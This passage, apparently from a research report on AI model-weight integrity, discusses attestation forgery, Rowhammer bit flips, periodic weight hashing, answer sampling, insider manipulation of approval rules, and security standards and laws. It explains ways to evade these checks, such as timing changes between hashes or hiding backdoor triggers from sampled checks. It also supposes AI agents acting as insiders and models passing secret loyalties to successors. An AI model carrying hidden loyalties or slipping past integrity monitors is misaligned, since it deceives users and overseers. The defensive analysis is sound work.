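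The most useful defence they suggest is to accept reports only from a list of individual processors in places known to be secure. Otherwise, an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate a server in the company's data centre. The list means the attacker has to open one of the company's own machines, where there may be locked racks, cameras and a second technician. An AI company that owns its servers can easily make this list, and could remove a server from it as soon as somebody opened that server without permission.

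The attack reads the processor's memory modules, which plug into slots. The fast memory that holds the weights on large AI chips is inside the same package as the chip, so placing a device between the two seems much harder. But an attacker who can forge the attestation report doesn't need to reach that memory.

### Changes in memory after loading

The signed report describes the server at one moment. NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at start-up. A server may then run for weeks, during which a flaw in the serving software could let someone change the weights. Eclypsium also demonstrated changing a running model through the server's support chips.

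An attacker can also change memory without permission to write to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that electrical interference flips bits in a neighbouring row. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, University of Toronto, 2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. A single flipped bit cut the accuracy of an image classifier from 80% to 0.1%. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the model, and the memory's error correction was off. Error correction repairs single flipped bits, and NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on. Guo and Tomlinson list such attacks among the threats to AI data centres.

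One bit can do this much damage because computers store part of each weight as an exponent of two. In a common two-byte format, flipping the exponent's highest bit turns a weight of 0.02 into about 1,311. A change that large is likely to ruin a model's answers, so it suits sabotage. Giving a model a hidden loyalty through bit flips would be much harder, because the attacker would have to find and flip the particular bits that produce it.

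The obvious solution is to hash the weights again at intervals while the model is running. Spoczynski and Melara's software has a monitoring mode that does this, every 30 seconds in their example. They put the speed of GPU memory at 1 TB per second or more. If the 400 GB checkpoint is spread over eight GPUs, each can read its 50 GB in about 0.05 seconds, or 0.2% of the time between checks. Hashing takes longer than reading, but even if each check took one second, it would use only about 3% of the GPU's time.

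Servers often rearrange weights to suit the GPU, so the bytes in memory may not match the files in the manifest. The loader can first check the files against the manifest, then hash the rearranged weights immediately after loading them and use that digest as the reference for later checks. Each new result should go into a signed report with a new nonce, because if the server only wrote the result to its own log, an administrator could keep sending the verifier an old one.

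An attacker who knows when the checks happen could alter the weights just after one and restore them just before the next. Random timing makes this much riskier. If checks happen at random, on average every 30 seconds, the chance that a change lasting t seconds escapes them all is e^(−t/30). A 10-second change would go undetected 72% of the time, but a five-minute change only about once in 22,000 attempts.

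Some mismatches will be accidental. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, and they expect hardware failures every day in a large data centre. The server should stop using the affected weights whether the change was accidental or deliberate. The security team could then compare the altered copy with the original, since a single flipped bit would look very different from a change to ten whole neurons.

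Re-hashing the weights works against someone who changes them from outside the virtual machine. It is much weaker against someone who has taken control inside it, because that person could also alter the program that computes the hash, or leave the weights alone and rewrite the model's answers. A company can make such a takeover less likely by giving nobody a way to log in to a running virtual machine, even for repairs.

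### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA claims that its newer GPUs run at nearly the same speed in confidential mode, but gives no figures alongside the claim. Chrapek and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% drop in language model throughput on H100 GPUs. The drop shrank with longer inputs and more simultaneous requests.

Most of the extra work comes from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the GPU. The weights cross that connection once. After that, the traffic is mostly questions and answers, which are tiny by comparison. At the upper figure of 8%, a company with 1,000 servers would need about 87 more to do the same work, a substantial expense for equipment of this kind.

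### Checking answers without trusted chips

Attestation requires trusting the companies that make the chips, and TEE.fail shows that an attacker may be able to forge an attestation report. Another approach is to test whether the answers came from the approved model.

A tester who sees only a model's answers can use statistics to detect a substitute. Two copies of the same model can answer the same question differently by chance, so the tester has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the approved model answers yes to a question 50% of the time and a substitute does so 60% of the time. To have a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the substitute, the tester needs about 265 answers. If the substitute answers yes 51% of the time, the tester needs about 27,000. Even a 5% false alarm rate would cause trouble in regular use, because an hourly test would raise more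 than one false alarm a day on average.

Comparing whole answers to many questions is more efficient. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the output of online services with output from reference copies of the same models. With an average of 10 answers per question, their test detected several kinds of alteration at a median rate of 77.4%. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers with a different distribution from those of Meta's published weights. Compression can cause such a difference, so a positive result doesn't establish that anyone tampered with a model.

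A company can run a stricter test on its own service because it has the approved weights and can record how each answer was made. If the server saves the question, the settings and the random numbers it used, a verifier can rerun the approved model and check whether it produces the same answer. This takes much less computation than replaying training. The verifier can also process all the words of a finished answer together, whereas the original server had to produce them one at a time. Rounding differences between chips cause the same problem as in replaying training, so the verifier should use the same type of chip or allow for small differences.

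The verifier doesn't need to check every answer. The formula for catching a corrupted training segment applies here too, and it gives the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer:

| Share of answers that differ from the approved model's | Checks needed |
|---|---:|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

These numbers assume that a check always recognizes a wrong answer and never rejects a right one.

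*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a system of this kind for two parties who don't trust each other's hardware. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, record what the operator's computers are doing. The operator keeps this record secret and gives the verifier only signed digests of it. Later, the verifier picks a random part of the record, and the operator has to supply the original data for that part to a secure environment for examination. Because the verifier already holds the digests, the operator can't change the record after learning which part the verifier picked. The design has been published for criticism but not yet tested in a laboratory.

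Inside a company, the security team could be the verifier and own the taps. Tom could then alter a server's software but not the team's record of what the server sent. But the taps would have to cover every route by which answers reach users, or he could send his answers through an untapped route.

Checking answers has a serious weakness against backdoors. The table shows the share of answers that differ, which can be tiny even if the altered model answers every request. For example, a model with a Lazarus edit might pass every check unless the verifier happened to pick a request containing the trigger.

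Checking answers therefore works best alongside attestation. Recomputing a few hundred answers a day could catch Tom diverting 1% of users to another model, even if he had forged the attestation reports. Attestation and re-hashing could catch a small edit that rarely changes an answer. To evade both, an attacker would need to forge reports and keep the altered answers rare.

### RAND's secure data centre

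All these checks are harder to rely on in an ordinary data centre, where many people and programs can reach the servers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a building designed only for running finished models. The design aims for Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five levels, which means protection against the most capable foreign governments. According to Irregular, RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights strongly recommended confidential computing, when available, for the top two levels.

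The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, so that breaking into one gives an attacker little control over the others. It uses data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification, for the most sensitive parts and for the rules by which the parts communicate. RAND recommends giving each component only the features it needs, since every extra feature is another thing an attacker might exploit and somebody has to check.

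RAND intends the design to protect integrity as well as confidentiality, and it would hinder several kinds of insider. An administrator could do little remotely, because the connections carry data only one way. Restricted physical access would also reduce opportunities for an attack like TEE.fail, which requires someone to open a server.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would be a poor fit for a public chatbot whose owner changes its prompt several times a week, or for an agent that needs to browse the web.

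RAND says such centres can be built now with proven technologies and wants detailed design work and prototyping to start, but it hasn't yet shown how a working centre performs. The design also does nothing about a backdoor that Tom planted during training.

### NIST's draft guidance

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, covers ordinary AI data centres. NIST published it in July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. The draft compares AI data centres with supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and lists the threats that the older guidance doesn't fully cover.

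Several of those threats involve changes to a running model. Guo and Tomlinson warn that employees, contractors and administrators could sabotage models, and they also count AI agents as insiders because agents can act on their own. They rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats because firmware runs beneath the operating system and can survive a complete reinstallation of it. One example is the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server's main board that lets administrators control the machine remotely. It can install firmware and change how the server starts.

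The draft recommends a hardware root of trust, a component that nobody can alter and that checks each piece of software before it runs, and confidential computing to keep data away from data centre operators and the host operating system. It describes each technology only briefly. A company would need more detail to know whether it had to hash the weights, who should set the reference values or how often to repeat the check.

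Guo and Tomlinson also want a technical mechanism that requires human approval before a model goes into production, mainly to prevent the accidental release of a wrong or unapproved model. They don't specify how the servers would enforce the decision or how many people should approve a model, so approval from one careless or dishonest person might satisfy the recommendation.

The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, its physical security and the staff to a related project, although TEE.fail depends on those things. Following the draft is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein expects that the final version may appear in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the firm also observes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, users and model owners, but puts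 more emphasis on operators.

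## Insiders who control the safeguards, and what policies and laws require

Servers enforce the rules they are given, but someone can usually change those rules. Suppose a release needs approval from three of five named people, and Nadia, who administers the approval system, can edit the list of names alone. She can replace three names with accounts she controls, approve an altered checkpoint from each account, and then restore the list. This lets her release a change by herself that would otherwise require three approvers to collude.

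If a release takes m approvals and a change to the rules takes r, an attacker needs only the smaller number. While r is one, raising m from three to ten makes no difference to Nadia. Changing the rules must therefore take at least as many approvals as changing the model. The same is true of every setting that a safeguard depends on:

| Setting | What somebody who controls it alone could do |
|---|---|
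| Accepted signers | Add their own name, so that servers load checkpoints they signed |
| Trusted log witnesses | Replace the outside witnesses with machines they run |
| Approver list and number of approvals | Approve their own request through several accounts |
| Registration of security keys | Register a new key for each approver and sign in all their names |
| Reference values for attestation | Approve a loader that doesn't hash the weights |
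| Emergency bypass | Declare an emergency and skip the other checks |

Companies can easily overlook how security keys are registered. Approvers sometimes lose their keys, and a help desk issues new ones. If one member of the help desk can do this for any approver, that person can act as all of them. Registering a key should count as a change to the approval rules, and the system should notify the approver through a separate channel.

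The requirement also applies to r itself, because somebody might be able to change it. The Update Framework, a design for distributing software updates safely, avoids an endless chain of administrators by having keyholders approve changes to their own list. A new list is valid only if enough people on the old list and enough people on the new list sign it. The old keyholders' signatures show that they agreed to the change, and the new keyholders' signatures show that their keys work. Sigstore protects its root keys this way, with five keyholders, any three of whom can sign a new list.

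Removing people from the list of approvers can also be an attack. Suppose an insider has one accomplice among 50 approvers, and the system picks one approver at random for each request. He has a 2% chance of getting his accomplice. If someone first removes 40 honest approvers, his chance rises to 10%. But a company must be able to cut off a stolen key within minutes. It could let one person suspend a key for a day and require the full number of approvals to remove it permanently. Suspending keys shouldn't lower the number of approvals a release needs. That way, an attacker who suspends too many keys will only block releases, which people will notice.

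Delaying rule changes also helps. When a change takes effect two days after its approval and the system notifies every approver immediately, Nadia succeeds only if nobody notices her false names for two days.

An emergency bypass is harder to design because waiting for approvals delays urgent fixes. Suppose five people are on call at night and each has a 70% chance of answering within 15 minutes. At least two will answer in that time 97% of the time, but at least three only 84% of the time, so a rule that needs three would delay an urgent fix beyond 15 minutes about one night in six. One person could still switch the service off or return it to an approved fallback, so the rule would delay only fixes that need something new. The company would lose some revenue while it waited for the third person, but that seems better than letting one or two people load new weights at night. If the company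 does keep a bypass with fewer approvals, an attacker needs only that many, so the bypass should at least expire quickly, alert every approver and not allow anyone to edit the rules.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The best public example of people sharing control over a set of rules comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A security system called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to these translations so that software can detect a forgery. Each signing key gets its authority from a key above it, and the root key is at the top. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates internet names, keeps the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California. It normally uses the key four times a year, in a ceremony that goes roughly as follows:

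1. Two employees, the ceremony administrator and an internal witness, enter the secure room together. Neither can get in alone.
2. Two other employees each open one safe. One safe holds the signing device, and the other holds smart cards in locked boxes.
3. At least three of the site's seven "crypto officers" unlock their boxes and take out their cards. These officers are volunteers from the internet community who don't work for ICANN or for Verisign, the company that handles the everyday signing.
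4. The administrator starts a laptop that has no storage of its own from a disc, after the participants have checked the disc's digest.
5. A Verisign representative reads aloud the digest of the request that Verisign sent, and everyone compares it with the digest on the screen.
6. Three officers' cards activate the device, which signs the request.
7. The participants seal the equipment in numbered, tamper-evident bags and return it to the safes.

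ICANN publishes the script, streams the ceremony and employs outside auditors. Reading the digest aloud addresses the weakness that the Bybit thieves exploited. The spoken digest comes from Verisign's own records, so an attacker who controlled only the screen couldn't change it.

Using outside officers reduces the risk that a manager could order enough people to misuse the key. Suppose each participant has an independent 5% chance of being willing to misuse it. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are willing is about 0.38%. The chance that all four employees are willing is 0.05⁴, so the chance that both groups are willing is about one in 43 million. If the employees are not independent, and there is a 5% chance that a manager orders all four to cheat and they obey, the chance of misuse rises to about one in 5,300. If the officers were also employees who obeyed that manager,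 it would be one in 20.

The DNS root key signs the keys that Verisign will use over the next few months to sign daily changes. This allows authority to be granted through a slow process involving many people, while routine work goes through a faster one. An AI company could divide its approvals the same way. At a quarterly ceremony with outsiders present, it could sign the approver list, the accepted signers and the rules for setting reference values. Two or three employees could then approve each release under those rules.

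In February 2020, ICANN postponed a ceremony for several days because a safe wouldn't open and a locksmith had to drill it. Two months later, the pandemic prevented officers from travelling. Some mailed the keys to their boxes to ICANN, whose employees used the cards inside on their behalf, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. This weakened the separation between employees and outsiders, but ICANN explained the exception in advance and streamed the ceremony. A company that has to make an exception to its rules could also explain it in advance and let at least its auditors watch.

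### Executives

An executive can change a model's settings without editing them personally if the staff who control them follow orders. Banerjee and Aarne argue that senior leaders face weaker constraints than other insiders because they can often override security controls, describe unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They expect the temptation to be greatest if AI capabilities suddenly jump, for example because AI systems have begun to improve themselves. A chief executive could then make a very capable model secretly loyal to them and use it to shape policy and public debate. Banerjee and Aarne also warn about junior engineers, who work directly on the weights and attract less attention than executives.

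People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and these people have sometimes refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, argues that a small group might need far fewer of them if AI systems can do their work. Davidson and his colleagues are especially concerned that a company leader could plant a secret loyalty in models that the government and armed forces later adopt. Those models might pass the loyalty on if they help to build their successors. The paper's recommendations include auditing models for secret loyalties and securing them even against senior insiders.

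This argument is mostly about future systems. There is no publicly confirmed case of an executive planting a secret loyalty in a model, and executives have reasons not to try.

These insiders have more to lose than most employees, but American law is less clear than one might expect. Banerjee and Aarne say the Economic Espionage Act plainly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other incidents would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests it against an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access. Two earlier rulings point in different directions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using permitted access for a bad purpose doesn't by itself exceed authorized access. But another part of the act covers intentional damage without authorization, and in 2017 a federal appeals court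 upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had sabotaged his employer's systems using access his job gave him. The 2017 ruling looks fairly strong against an employee who misuses similar access. It is weaker against a chief executive, who could claim to have authorized the change on the company's behalf.

Few chief executives could alter a model without help from staff, and anyone they ask might report them. If the work takes ten people and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 35%. If AI agents do most of the work and only two people have to know, that chance rises to 81%. Internal dissent is therefore likely to protect a company less as it automates more of its research, which supports Forethought's concern.

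Volkswagen's emissions fraud, one of Banerjee and Aarne's historical examples, suggests that staff may keep quiet about wrongdoing for a long time. The company's diesel cars had software that recognized official tests and reduced emissions only while they were running. This resembled a backdoor, except that the trigger produced the good behaviour. Several engineers and managers knew about the software for years. The fraud came to light after outside researchers measured emissions on ordinary roads and found that they didn't match the official results. The US settlement cost Volkswagen up to $14.7 billion, but the risk of such a penalty hadn't deterred the people involved.

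Executives also have a good reason to want override powers, because somebody has to take responsibility when a service is causing harm and the normal process is too slow. In most such cases, though, the power to stop the model is enough.

A second approver who reports to the same executive adds little protection, but this arrangement is difficult to avoid. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company's safeguards were good enough. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Staff could report violations anonymously, but the reports went to the same officer, who had to tell the board about any violation that posed a material risk. The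 board would have learned of a decision in time to object, but the policy didn't require its consent. To guard against a dishonest chief executive, a company would need at least one approver whom the chief executive can't dismiss.

### Outside co-signers, witnesses and evaluators

That approver could come from outside the company. Outsiders who witness a company's log make it hard to erase a record, but they sign any valid extension of the log, including one that records a backdoored model. An auditor can examine the reasons for a release, but usually only after it happens. An outside co-signer has more power, because the servers would refuse to load a model without the co-signer's signature.

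A co-signer could confirm that the digest matches the one in the evaluators' signed report, that the log entry is complete, that enough eligible people approved the release, and that nobody has changed the rules without permission. Software could check most of this in seconds. The co-signer shouldn't have to certify that the model is safe, since even approvers with full access to the weights can't establish that. An executive could still order a bad release, but would have to get it through the normal process and leave a record outside the company.

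The main objection is that a company would be giving an outside organization the power to stop its releases. That organization might go offline, demand favours or come under pressure from a government. The company could use three organizations and require signatures from any two, so that no single one could block a release. It could also keep the right to return to an earlier release without their signatures.

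Outsiders can bring security risks too. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a taskforce that the British defence and security institute set up to study these risks, including risks to the models themselves. An evaluator who can copy or edit weights is effectively another insider. A co-signer who handles only digests, signatures and test reports doesn't need that access, so that role seems safer.

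In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company could see far more than those who test a finished model for a few weeks, but whether they would constrain an insider depends on the terms of the arrangement. An evaluator who sees only what managers choose to show could be misled, as the signers at Bybit were. To be useful against tampering, evaluators would need to read the release log directly, compute digests on the servers themselves and report to somebody other than the executives they are watching. If they can only give advice, they may expose a bad release but can't stop it.

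The evaluators' independence also depends on who can dismiss them. If the company pays them and can end their contract at any time, they have a reason to avoid conflict with it. Giving them a fixed term and letting only the board or a regulator dismiss them would reduce this pressure.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Company policies could require such protections, but most were written to prevent weight theft. The clearest example is the version of Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard that took effect on 14 May 2025.

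The footnote that excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who can get access to the systems that process weights, also excluded insiders working for a state. Another part of the standard excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, including through "insider compromise".

Anthropic explained that it expected testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. This is reasonable for theft, because one capability that triggered ASL-3 was helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and a large state already has experts who don't need that help. The reasoning doesn't extend to tampering, because a foreign government could gain a great deal by planting a backdoor in a model used by millions of people, even if its scientists learned nothing from the model.

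The standard included some measures that also protect against unauthorized changes. Anthropic expected to use binary authorization, integrity checks on software components and controls against tampering with accounts. These could hinder a sophisticated insider, but the standard didn't require Anthropic to show that they would stop one.

Anthropic made the change about a week before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research argued that the company had quietly weakened the standard just before having to meet it. He also thought the exclusion could cover many technical employees, because ordinary research involves systems that process weights.

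Other critics asked whether the exclusion extended to the cloud companies that run Claude. Taken literally, the footnote's definition could include anyone with login or physical access to the right machines. One critic estimated that this might be 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers might have expected 50 to 100. The critics argued that if cloud staff weren't excluded, Anthropic had promised to stop them and probably couldn't, since an expert team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract the weights.

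In Anthropic's defence, a company can still guard against attackers outside its standard's scope. Theft by a senior engineer would still be a security incident, and Anthropic promised further protection at higher levels. Anthropic staff also said they considered the standard to cover attacks by cloud employees without authorized access to the weights. Amazon says its servers give no employee, however senior, a way to read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim when it reviewed the design. This is a good answer to concerns about a remote administrator, but it is less convincing against somebody who opens the machine, an attack that TEE.fail later demonstrated on other protected servers.

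Anthropic admitted openly that it wasn't promising to stop its most dangerous insiders, which is more useful than a vague promise to stop everyone.

Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, is a complete rewrite built around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, so the 2025 footnote no longer states current policy. To learn which insiders Anthropic is trying to stop, a reader now has to check what the company reports about its safeguards as well as the policy.

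Other developers' 2025 commitments had a similar emphasis. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* presented its security measures as protection against the exfiltration (theft) of weights and tied them to RAND's security levels. OpenAI's safety documents from that year listed access controls, monitoring and an insider-risk programme, and also described protecting weights mainly in terms of exfiltration. Many of these measures would help against an employee who overwrites a file, but neither company set a comparable standard for preventing overwrites.

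### RAND's Security Level 3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) focuses more on insiders, setting out 262 controls to protect weights from them and from organized cybercrime. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. A company should be able to phase in the controls over six to 12 months.

RAND names insider threats as one of the two main dangers for SL3, whereas Anthropic left insiders with access to the weights out of its similarly named ASL-3. RAND adapted SL3's controls from NIST's catalogue, which has rules for approving changes and checking integrity as well as keeping secrets. SL3 should therefore give some protection against tampering, even though RAND's work on weights began with a focus on theft.

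SL3 is voluntary. Its controls are published, but no established body yet inspects whether AI developers follow them, so a company can claim to follow them without an outside inspection. In an earlier study, RAND looked at how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors make organizations comply with security standards, and identified four foundations of a successful compliance system, including leadership.

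### The SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for stopping insiders. The draft, version 0.1, is meant to protect AI systems from the most capable governments, in an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It explicitly covers integrity as well as confidentiality, and includes backdoors planted through training data among the dangers.

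The draft uses five sensitivity levels for staff, from ordinary employees at level 1 to custodians of the weights at level 5. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The requirements become stricter as access increases:

- From level 3, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- At level 4, they must also give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their references.
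- At level 5, they face intensive monitoring of their work on restricted systems and some restrictions after they leave the company. The company also repeats their screening every 13 months, compared with every 18 months at level 1.

The draft requires two people to authorize critical operations on protected models or the keys that guard them, and at least one person authorizing an operation on weights must be a level 5 custodian. It calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a key between people. It also requires two authorized people to be present at all times in the rooms that house the system, which would make it hard for one technician to attach a device like the one used in TEE.fail.

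The weights sit in isolated "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code can run. The draft bans interactive coding there, so Tom couldn't open a session and edit a few neurons by hand. He would have to put the edit into a program, submit it for testing and get it signed. All outside data stays in a separate area until software screens it for poisoning, and people review whatever the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

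The draft classifies misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leaves controls designed specifically for them to a later version. Some of its general rules would restrict AI agents anyway. Research experiments that a model writes and runs must be confined to environments with limited privileges, outside the enclaves. An agent then couldn't overwrite the weights directly, though it might still persuade a person to approve harmful code. The draft doesn't specify whether an agent can count as one of the two people who authorize an operation, and a later version should.

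Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can investigate its employees well enough to find a foreign agent, and suggest it may need government help. The draft relies on dual authorization partly for this reason.

The draft's rules for buildings adapt a US government system in which an official accredits each secure facility. The draft gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager, either of whom may answer to the chief executive. This is a weakness in a standard that treats insiders as a serious threat, and an outside accreditor would be more convincing.

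The protected network is cut off from outside networks and supports training and internal use, so the draft does little to directly protect a public chatbot. A company could prepare a model under these rules and then send a signed copy to its public servers, where somebody else would need to check it.

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit project behind the draft, wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it states that current best practice falls short and that, on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. By then, AI agents will be among the main insiders, so controls written specifically for them seem more urgent than the draft's schedule implies.

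### What the laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Large developers are those that have annual revenue above $500 million and train the most computing-intensive models. The framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

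"Modification" covers tampering, and "internal" parties include employees, executives and probably contractors. The act doesn't define "unreleased", which could describe the weights of models that aren't yet available to anyone, or weights that the developer hasn't published for download. The second reading seems better, because the act uses a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to others. The weights behind a public chatbot would then remain unreleased, and so protected, for as long as the company kept them secret. Under the first reading, they would lose protection when the chatbot became available to users.

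Even on the broader reading, the law doesn't set a minimum standard. A developer must describe its practices and follow them, so it could comply with fairly weak ones. The clause also doesn't mention system prompts, so it wouldn't have covered the changes to Grok.

The rules on reporting incidents are narrower. Unauthorized modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a company found a backdoor before anyone used it, this provision wouldn't require a report, although the discovery would be useful to customers and other developers. A company must report most critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the act doesn't require an independent audit.

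New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law, so it probably treats model weights similarly. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A specialist office should be better able than an attorney general to notice when a company's description of its security is too vague to test.

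The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out more specific protections. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way of meeting the EU's AI Act. The code's security commitment refers to unauthorized release, unauthorized access and theft, and doesn't list modification separately. Several of its detailed measures would still hinder tampering, including background checks on people who can read or write the weights, checks of training data for signs of tampering, and protection against sabotage by the models themselves.

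*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from the AI evaluation organization METR, shows how a developer might turn the code into company policy. It calls for encryption of unreleased weights, limits on unmonitored internal access and measures against insiders. But one of its sample security goals is to prevent "theft of model weights". Although METR doesn't present the template as its recommendation, it suggests that a company could easily write a compliant policy that barely addresses unauthorized changes.

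The code exempts a model that is less capable than one the public can already download. This is sensible for theft, since a thief would gain little, but it is a poor rule for integrity because people may rely on an older, weaker model every day, and a backdoor in it could harm them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. An auditor could test whether one executive can override the release process, a danger that the laws barely mention. But the accord has no legal force, so its value depends on how much the companies let their auditors examine.

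| Policy, standard or law | Changes or only theft? | Which models? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard (2025) | Mainly theft | Models that need ASL-3, before and after release | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with planned audits |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies (2025) | Mainly theft | Models above set capability levels | Mainly the companies |
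| RAND's SL3 | Probably both | Any whose weights a company protects this way | No required inspector |
| SL5 draft | Both | Models in training and internal use | Mainly the company |
| California's SB 53 | Both | "Unreleased" weights, probably including secret weights in public services | Attorney general, with no required audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably both | Probably the same as in California | State oversight office and attorney general |
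| EU Code of Practice | Mainly theft and unauthorized access, with some measures against tampering | Advanced models until their weights are public or deleted | EU AI Office |
| White House accord | Internal controls in general | The signatories' advanced AI | External auditors, without legal force |

Where nobody has to inspect the safeguards, a regulator may depend on employees to report violations. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, and it bars retaliation against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who notices that Nadia has edited the approver list might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but it may be hard to tell whether a suspicious edit to an internal list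 breaks any law.
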